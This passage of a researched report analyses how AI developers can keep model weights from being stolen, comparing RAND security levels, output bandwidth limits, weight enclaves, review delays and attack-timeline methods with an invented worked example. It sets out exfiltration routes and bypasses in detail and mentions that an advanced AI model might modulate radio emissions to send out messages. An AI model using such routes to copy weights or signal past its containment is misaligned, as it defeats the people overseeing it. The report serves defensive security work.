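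Extra channels speed up a theft, just as a smaller copy does. If ten connections each have their own limit of 4.4 Mbit/s, an attacker who uses them all needs 50 hours instead of 500. RAND therefore applies its SL4 limit to the total across all connections of a protected site. But it allows several such sites, each with its own copy of the weights. Twenty sites that each release 5 per cent of the weights a year could together release a full copy in that time, if the attacker took a different part from each. A company should therefore count the output of all its copies together.

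A patient thief can also stay well below the limit and hide the data among ordinary results, so an alarm that responds to unusual volume might never go off. At a tenth of the 4.4 Mbit/s, the whole terabyte would take almost seven months, but a 100-gigabyte copy would take only about three weeks.

Without detection, the limit can protect the weights only if copying them takes longer than the model remains worth stealing. If that is two years and a useful copy takes up 100 gigabytes, the limit would have to be about 13 kbit/s. That is more than 3,600 times lower than the 46 Mbit/s at which copying just outlasts a 48-hour response.

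### What a strict limit costs

As an example for SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected site over its connections each year should total no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights, though it says the right threshold needs more research. For one terabyte of weights, the limit would be 50 gigabytes a year.

| RAND's example | What it covers | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
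|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 kilobytes an hour | A server on which researchers run their own code on the weights | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | All continuous connections of a protected site | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | Everything that leaves an isolated network, including drives and paper | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL5 figure comes on top of the SL4 controls, so it is less generous than it looks next to the others. It covers material that several people must review and approve before it leaves, which RAND expects to happen rarely. It is also a fixed amount, which would come to 6 per cent of the weights a year for a ten-terabyte model.

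At SL3, RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A single researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes. But a personal quota depends on identity, so it protects less well against stolen accounts. Someone who could log in as all 50 researchers would need two months.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful for preventing theft and had little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

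How much a limit of 13 kilobits per second would restrict a model's use probably depends on what the model is for. A token of plain text takes up about four bytes, so the limit allows roughly 400 tokens, or 300 words, a second. A research group could work within that, especially if it needs only summaries of its experiments, but a public chatbot with millions of users could not.

For public services at SL5, RAND instead proposes keeping the weights inside tamper-proof devices, similar to those that guard the most sensitive cryptographic keys. The hardware would let users run and fine-tune the model but would have no function for releasing the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device, and it listed open questions such as how to synchronise weights between chips during training.

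The objection that output limits are ineffective would also be stronger if models shrank. RAND acknowledges that the limits may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous enough to protect. An attacker could send a one-gigabyte model out over a 13-kilobit-per-second connection in about a week.

### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues avoids the problem of public services by covering only development, training and internal use, on a network with no outside connections. That network contains "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even to the rest of the company's protected network.

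The draft gives no figure for this limit and lists what it should be among its open questions. It recommends that companies set the limit low enough that theft would take unacceptably long even if nobody noticed it. This depends on the weights being much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't.

Companies can reduce how much data has to leave the enclave by moving systems that need a lot of data into it, combining results before sending them, or removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

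The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. Researchers must submit their code for testing and a cryptographic signature before it can run there. A custodian or intruder therefore can't simply enter a command to copy the weights, or write a quick program to compress them before sending them out.

However, this ban is a barrier of permission, and an attacker who has a signing key or can exploit a flaw in an approved program may get past it. Approved functions can also leak the weights when combined. In RAND's example, an attacker repeatedly runs a function that reads out a single weight until they have the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks and write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. They suggest having the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger blocks of code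 that have passed a check for leaks. If both the ban and these checks fail, the output limit still determines how long the copying takes.

The enclaves make it much harder to train one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single building and may not have a direct network link to another, so any data above the output limit has to travel on encrypted drives. But computers that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. If a training run needed, say, 10,000 exchanges and a courier made one trip a day, it would take about 27 years. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule. Their one example of a different approach, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning that exchanges updates by drive once a day.

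### Carrying the weights out by hand

A person who walks out with a one-terabyte drive in an hour moves data at an average of 2.2 Gbit/s, 500 times the 4.4 Mbit/s output limit in the example. The limit does not delay data that leaves on the drive.

RAND's SL5 measures are meant to close this route. Drives and other media that leave the isolated network must hold less than a hundredth of the weights, and guards and colleagues supervise everyone who enters. Staff inspect the devices inside about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorized hardware. RAND concedes that keeping people from carrying digital technology in or out may become harder over time.

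RAND's rule on small media conflicts with the draft's plan to move large transfers by drive, because a drive carrying updates for a whole model must be large enough to hold a whole model. The draft requires encryption and physical safeguards for these transfers, so a thief who steals the drive also needs the key. But a 256-bit key can pass through the output limit of 13 kilobits per second in a fiftieth of a second. A company that ships encrypted weights therefore depends on keeping the key secret, and an exploit or an insider can remove that protection. Splitting the key between several people, as the draft suggests, makes the protection harder to remove.

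An attacker may also wait for the company to move the weights itself, for example to a new data centre. RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. This requirement reduces how often the opportunity arises, but the output limit offers no protection during an approved transfer.

### Can an attacker remove the limit itself?

If the bandwidth limit is a setting in a router, an attacker with an administrator's account can change it. RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, for example through cables that can't carry more data, so that nobody can raise it by sending a command. SL4 also requires every connection to the outside to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs.

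More complex limiting hardware can still have flaws. At SL5, RAND recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component behaves as its specification says, for the hardware that the weights' security depends on. But a proof about the design doesn't show that the manufacturer built that design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies an AI chip during manufacture can bypass all its other protections, and the same could happen to a limiting device. Two devices in series, from different suppliers, would help as they do with encryption, since the slower one sets the rate.

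An insider with access to the room could replace the cable, and data can also leave without one. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves that a nearby receiver may be able to read, and according to the draft, an advanced AI model might vary these waves to send messages. The draft requires shielding around the whole area and shielded racks for the enclave systems that process the protected models.

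### Waiting periods

Time-buffered review, another of RAND's SL4 measures, makes everyone wait before they can change the code that controls access to the weights. RAND suggests at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it. Otherwise an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight, before anyone else saw it.

Suppose the custodian in the invented example can copy the weights only after changing this code. With the 24-hour wait and the original 10 hours of copying, the custodian would finish 34 hours after proposing the change, too soon for a 48-hour response. The waiting period would have to exceed 38 hours for that response to be in time. But a reviewer who recognises the change as malicious can stop the attack at once by rejecting it.

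The 24-hour wait adds little protection if nobody looks at the change before it ends. If a proposal is submitted on a Friday evening, the wait could end before most staff return.

RAND describes time-buffered review as a limit enforced by software, so a flaw in the program that counts the hours could remove the delay, as could an emergency override. RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass normal controls in a crisis. If one person can use such an override to skip the wait, an analyst should enter a delay of zero for an attacker who controls that person's account.

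### Minutes for a guard, days for a network

Responding faster has the same effect on the timeline as slowing the copying. For buildings, the SL5 draft adopts alarm response times from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold classified material. Responders have 5 minutes if the material is accessible outside containers, and 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when the room is empty. By comparison, Microsoft took at least nine days to shut out the intruders who used the stolen signing key.

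The next table gives the highest output limit that would outlast each response if the alarm came as soon as copying began.

| Response time | Highest limit for 1 terabyte | Highest limit for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27 Gbit/s | 2.7 Gbit/s |
| 15 minutes | 8.9 Gbit/s | 890 Mbit/s |
| 4 hours | 560 Mbit/s | 56 Mbit/s |
| 48 hours | 46 Mbit/s | 4.6 Mbit/s |
| 9 days | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |

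If the invented company could cut the connection within 5 minutes of an alarm, the probability of interrupting the custodian would be 0.30, even if copying still took the original 10 hours. The 4.4 Mbit/s limit gave the same probability with a 48-hour response.

A network team can't easily respond as fast as guards. A guard goes to the door where the sensor went off, but a network analyst may first have to work out whether the alert is real, which accounts the attacker is using and what else would stop working if the team shut those accounts down. Guards don't have this advantage with a custodian, who is allowed in the room and may not set off any alarm.

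An automatic cut-off could remove much of this difference. An output limit makes a cut-off easier to design because it keeps normal traffic out of the weight store small and predictable. Anthropic described an early version in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its "preliminary" controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and its systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to reach limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

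Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives no figure for the limit. It says the security measures were meant to protect the weights against non-state attackers, so they aren't evidence of what would work against an OC5 operation. Anthropic reported that, as a side benefit, setting the limits forced it to find out how data left its systems. A company needs that knowledge to tell a theft from a routine transfer.

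An automatic cut-off will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and a false alarm may stop a training run. If a company raises the threshold to avoid this, a thief can stay below it by copying more slowly. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, protecting the weights takes priority over keeping the system available, and staff may not break the security rules even to repair a system that is down.

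## How can an assessor use a timeline when barriers may vanish?

An assessor can calculate the timeline several times, each time leaving out whatever one exploit, stolen account or accomplice could remove. The assessor can then report the lowest probability of interruption and the event that causes it. Sandia tried a version of this in 2005 on a model of a building whose locks and alarms depended on computer networks. Much of Sandia's later work on delay has tried to describe delay times more accurately, which helps less when a delay may be zero.

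### Delays as distributions

Delay tests are expensive and often destroy the barrier, so a site may have only a few measurements of each task. Analysts traditionally add up the average times, or halve them to allow for a skilled attacker. In *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) proposed giving each task a range of possible times instead. In their Bayesian method, the analyst starts with a distribution based on expert judgment or older tests and updates it with new results. In one illustration, the earlier evidence suggests an average time of 30 and the new tests average 15. The combined estimate is 24.1 after one new test and 16.1 after ten.

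The team tried the method on data from real barriers, whose details it withheld for security reasons. The attacker had to complete 28 tasks to get through seven barriers, and testers had performed each task between one and twelve times. The average times add up to 54 minutes, half of which is 27 minutes. The Bayesian method gives a median of 58 minutes and a 95 per cent range from 38 minutes to almost four hours.

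The range shows the uncertainty better than a single total, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has the keys. Rivera and colleagues assume task times follow a lognormal distribution, which allows only times above zero. This suits a person cutting through a wall better than EASI's bell curve, which gives negative times a small probability. But someone with a key or a helpful guard might need far less than 38 minutes. More tests of people cutting through walls would only make the analyst more confident in a range that doesn't apply to that attacker.

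The same report considers tasks that an attacker can fail for good, for example by stripping the thread of a bolt. Rivera and colleagues leave the task times alone and multiply the attacker's chance of success by the probability of making no such error. Representing the failure as an infinitely long task might produce a distribution with two separate peaks, which would be awkward to use. An assessor could treat a vanished barrier similarly, by keeping the distribution for attackers who have to work through the barrier and calculating a separate result for those who don't. Anyone who reuses the report's mathematics should check it first, because one of its formulas gives a probability of interruption of −3.24 for the invented five-step example. The EASI formula, which the report also prints, gives the correct 0.76.

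Osborn, Brooks and Thompson, in *Risk-Informed Access Delay Timeline Development*, take the chance of failure further. Experts give a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of the chance that an attacker will complete each task. The analyst turns these into a distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like counts of earlier successes and failures. After k successes in n new tests, the average estimate is:

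(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

Suppose experts think an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of opening a lock, and the analyst gives their opinion the weight of two tests, so that a is 1.6 and b is 0.4. If testers then open the lock in one of four attempts, the estimate falls to 2.6 ÷ 6, or 43 per cent.

Small disagreements between experts can greatly change the result of a long timeline. Osborn and colleagues used a timeline with 60 tasks. If an expert gives the attacker a 0.99 chance of completing each task, the chance of completing all 60 is 0.55, but at 0.95 per task it is 0.05. With only five tasks, the results would be 0.95 and 0.77. An analyst who divides the same attack into more steps can therefore make it look less likely to succeed. In an example from Sandia National Laboratories' slides *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022), two individual experts and one group produced timelines,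 and their estimates varied so much that Sandia had low confidence in the numerical results.

Adding a chance of failure to the calculation can only make the attacker appear weaker. That may be realistic for a burglar with power tools, but a custodian who copies the weights has almost no tasks that could fail. Osborn and colleagues also don't explicitly model correlations between tasks, so if one stolen password makes ten tasks easy, the calculation still treats success at each task as independent.

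### Taking barriers out of the model

Gordon and Wyss (2005) compared two ways to account for an attacker who can switch off locks and sensors through a network in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*. They used a simple facility with a fence, a portal and a vault, and chose the numbers arbitrarily to see how the methods behaved. In one version, the attacker needs 1 minute at the fence, 20 at the portal and 9 at the vault, for a total of 30 minutes, which equals the response time. One network controls the fence's sensor and delay, and another controls the sensors at the portal and the vault.

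Gordon and Wyss's "expected value" method multiplies each value that a network controls by the chance that the network withstands an attack. If that chance is 0.25, the fence's detection probability falls from 0.3 to 0.075 and its delay from one minute to 15 seconds. In an actual attack the fence would either work or fail, so no attacker would face these averaged values. Their "bounding" method assumes that the attack on the network has succeeded, sets the affected delays and detection probabilities to zero, and runs EASI on what remains. They preferred bounding because it shows which losses matter and when an attacker would do better to ignore the network and break in by force.

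The bounding method then combines the result with the chance that the attack on the network succeeds:

chance that the defence holds = 1 − (chance of defeating what remains) × (chance of defeating the network)

This last step can overstate the defence's chance of holding. Suppose the attacker in the invented five-step example has an exploit for the weight store that works half the time. If it works, the attacker has a 0.34 chance of stealing the weights, so the formula gives the defence a 0.83 chance of holding. That is better than the 0.76 against an attacker with no exploit, because the formula treats a failed exploit as the end of the attack. Wyss, Sholander and colleagues, in *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, point out that an attacker whose first stage fails can still attack in the ordinary way. If nobody notices the failed exploit and it takes no time,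 the true figure is halfway between 0.66 and 0.76, or 0.71.

The most useful part of the procedure doesn't need this formula. As Wyss and colleagues describe it, the analyst picks a point in the network, assumes the attacker controls it, and assesses the site as if everything controlled from that point no longer existed. The analyst then does the same for combinations of points. The analyst can calculate what would happen after the attacker gains control without knowing how likely that is.

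An assessor needs to test removing barriers in combination. Gordon and Wyss suggest that a site can avoid spending more on protecting an element if removing it doesn't change the result. That advice is risky when two barriers share a flaw, as the research cluster and the weight store may in the invented example.

*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes PACRAT, a program that puts rooms and network zones on one map. The team started from ATLAS, which searches a physical site for its weakest paths. In PACRAT, a simulated attacker moves between areas, avoiding attention until a sensor goes off and then hurrying. Running the simulation many times can reveal routes the analyst hadn't thought of. The team modelled an electrical substation, where the attacker had to open a switch by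 hand or by computer, and a site from which a thief had to remove an object.

PACRAT can represent one event that opens many barriers. For example, an attacker who reaches the server that controls access can open every password-controlled lock on the site. To model an insider, the analyst places the attacker's starting point further inside. In one case, the team found that having separate alarms and access control made a system more secure than its operators had claimed.

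The program's weakness is its data. MacDonald and colleagues write that measured delays and detection rates are not widely available for network safeguards, and their sample values are notional. In those values, two-factor login delays a hurrying attacker twice as long as one trying to avoid notice, the reverse of what one would expect. The only safeguards given no delay are cameras and sensors, which aren't meant to slow anyone down. An analyst who wants to model a lock losing its delay has to enter that event deliberately.

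| Approach | What its developers tried it on | Exploit | Stolen account | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay distributions (Rivera and colleagues) | 28 tasks at seven real barriers | No, every time is above zero | No, for the same reason | Only with a new timeline that starts further in |
| Chance of task success (Osborn and colleagues) | A 60-task example | No separate case for a bypass | No, and one password may affect many tasks | Only with a new timeline |
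| Expected values (Gordon and Wyss) | An invented three-layer facility | Hides it in an average | Hides it in an average | No, the attack starts outside |
| Bounding (Gordon and Wyss) | The same facility | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the analyst deletes the barriers already passed |
| PACRAT (MacDonald and colleagues) | A substation and a theft | Yes, if the analyst enters the event | Yes, if the analyst enters the event | Yes, through the starting point |

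### A stress test of the five-step example

The bounding idea works for model weights with only small changes. The assessor removes barriers from the timeline, one at a time and then in groups, and recalculates the probability of interruption without guessing how likely each loss is. In the invented example, the response takes 48 hours and each sensor has a 0.3 chance of detecting the attacker. The middle column below shows the results if the sensors still work when the delay disappears, and the right-hand column shows the results if the sensors at the affected steps fail too.

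| Steps that lose their delay (invented example) | P(I) if the sensors there still work | P(I) if the sensors there fail too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A, B or C alone | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| D alone | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| E alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Any two of A, B and C | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| E with A, B or C | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| D with A or B | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| D with E | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| C with D | 0.30 | 0.30 |

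If the sensors keep working, the weight store is the only barrier whose loss matters by itself. The worst pair to lose is the research cluster and the weight store. If the sensors fail as well, losing any one of the first four steps lowers the result by ten points. An assessor who tested only for lost delay would conclude that the staff identity system hardly matters, although a stolen account could also make the sensor there fail.

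The assessor then moves the attacker's starting point to represent an insider, and combines this with an exploit for the weight store.

| Where the attacker starts (invented example) | P(I) | P(I) with an exploit that removes D's delay |
|---|---|---|
| A: internet-facing service | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| B: staff identity system | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| C: research cluster | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| D: weight store | 0.30 | 0 |
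| E: copying the weights out | 0 | 0 |

A custodian defeats this defence without an exploit, while a researcher who starts at D needs one, or an outside partner who has one. The company might have examined the exploit and the researcher separately and accepted both results, 0.66 and 0.30, without noticing that the exploit and the researcher together reduce the probability to zero.

Five barriers can vanish in 32 different combinations, including none and all. With 20 barriers there are more than a million combinations, and most have no plausible cause. An assessor can work faster by starting with the causes, such as a shared identity system or a custodian, and removing all the barriers that each one could open. A cause that opens four barriers needs one calculation, and the assessor can then combine it with other causes.

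For the invented company, the assessor might report that the probability of interruption is 0.30 if one flaw opens both the research cluster and the weight store, and zero if a custodian cooperates. The 0.76 applies only to an outsider who has to work through every barrier. Averaging these three figures would require knowing how often each kind of attack occurs, and the result would not be the probability of interrupting any one kind.

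### Tests that start inside the network

In an assumed-breach exercise, the company gives its testers something that a real attacker would have had to obtain, such as an employee's account, an employee's help, or a flaw that the security team doesn't know about. The testers can then spend their time finding out what happens after an attacker has a password, rather than spending weeks tricking someone into revealing one.

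Such an exercise can replace some of the invented numbers. Suppose testers with a researcher's account open the weight store in 12 hours instead of the 60 that the company assumed. The probability of interrupting an outsider without the account would then fall from 0.76 to 0.66. For a thief who has the account and whose logins nobody notices, it would fall from 0.30 to zero, because an alarm at the weight store would leave only 22 hours for a 48-hour response. The exercise can also measure how long the response takes, from the first alert until the testers lose access.

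Network testers could copy a practice from physical testing. According to Osborn and colleagues, physical testers often attack a barrier once without knowing anything about it, and again after engineers have shown them its likely weak points. The difference between the two attack times suggests how much of the delay came from ignorance, which an insider or a well-prepared state wouldn't share. Rivera and colleagues warn that testers get faster with practice, while a real attacker typically gets one chance at the real barrier. A fair comparison therefore needs two teams of similar skill, one for each attack.

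Each kind of help has its own limits as a test:

| What the testers receive | What the exercise can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's account | Time to the next barrier, and whether anyone notices the unusual use | How likely a thief is to get the account |
| An undisclosed flaw | Delay and detection at the barriers that remain | Whether a real exploit would also blind a sensor or open other barriers |
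| An employee's help | Whether colleagues question requests, and how fast the company cuts off access | How likely someone is to agree, or how they would behave under threat |

A company usually can't give its testers a real zero-day, so it may open a back door for them instead. The back door may leave different traces in the logs than a real exploit would, so the detection result is less reliable than the measured delay. An employee who helps with an exercise has permission and doesn't risk prison, so they may act more calmly than a real accomplice.

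RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4 include tests of insider threats and attempts to exfiltrate the weights. Testers can use a dummy file to avoid putting the real weights at risk. They should record the transfer's speed as well as its duration, because a thief may be able to shrink the real weights by rounding them, which a dummy file of random data wouldn't reveal. A failed attempt shows only that these testers didn't find a way to get the file out. If an attempt succeeds, the company knows that an equally capable attacker needs no more time than the testers did.

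### What an outsider would need to know

To check a developer's result, an outsider needs to know where the sensors are, how often they detect an attacker, how much work the attacker has left after each alarm, how long the response takes, and which attackers the figures describe. Anthropic's 2025 account of its protections specifies the attackers but omits the output limit, so a reader can't calculate how long copying the weights would take.

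Developers have some reason to keep detection figures secret, since a thief who knows an alarm's threshold can stay below it. A hardware output limit is less sensitive, since a thief who knows it still has to wait. If a company disclosed that a thief would have to copy one terabyte at no more than 10 Mbit/s, and that its slowest response in a drill took 48 hours, a reader could calculate that an alarm must come within about the first seven days of copying to stop the theft, but not how likely that alarm was.

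A company could also show the full calculation to an outside reviewer and publish only the results of the stress test. For each result, it would have to state which barriers it removed and which class of attacker it assumed, from OC1 to OC5. Otherwise, readers couldn't compare one company's 0.9 with another's 0.6, since the company with the lower figure might have assumed a much stronger attacker.

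### Is a single probability worth calculating?

Rivera and colleagues, who develop these tools, think the path-search programs rank paths of similar length reasonably well, but they advise analysts to "treat the actual PI values computed with significant skepticism" until a closer study is done. A PI of 0.76 looks like a measurement even if every input was a guess, and a manager who sees it rise to 0.83 may believe the company has become seven percentage points safer.

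The timeline may be worth keeping because it can show which improvement to make even if its probabilities are unreliable. Suppose the invented company can afford either a better sensor at the internet-facing service, which raises the chance of detection there from 0.3 to 0.6, or a cut in response time from 48 hours to 8.

| Attack (invented example) | P(I) now | P(I) with the better sensor | P(I) with the faster response |
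|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a bypass | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Exploit removes D's delay | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| One flaw removes the delay at C and D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| One flaw removes the delay at B, C and D | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Thief with a researcher's account, whose logins nobody notices | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Custodian who starts at E | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the ordinary calculation, the sensor looks like the better purchase. In every other row, the faster response is better because with it even an alarm during the copying leaves enough time to respond. This pattern matters more than the exact probabilities. If the existing sensors caught the attacker 20 per cent of the time instead of 30, the better sensor would also be the better choice against the exploit at D, but the faster response would still be better in the last four rows.

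Osborn and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case leads sites to concentrate on the shortest timelines, even those that require a very unlikely sequence of events. Sandia National Laboratories would rather direct money to stopping the attacks most likely to succeed. This is sensible for a site that can estimate those chances, but an AI company can't easily do so for a state that chooses its exploits and recruits insiders in advance. Osborn and colleagues' objection does apply to a stress test that removes every barrier and every sensor, because the result is always zero and no improvement looks better than any other. The assessor can avoid this by removing a barrier only if they can name the flaw, account or person that would open it.
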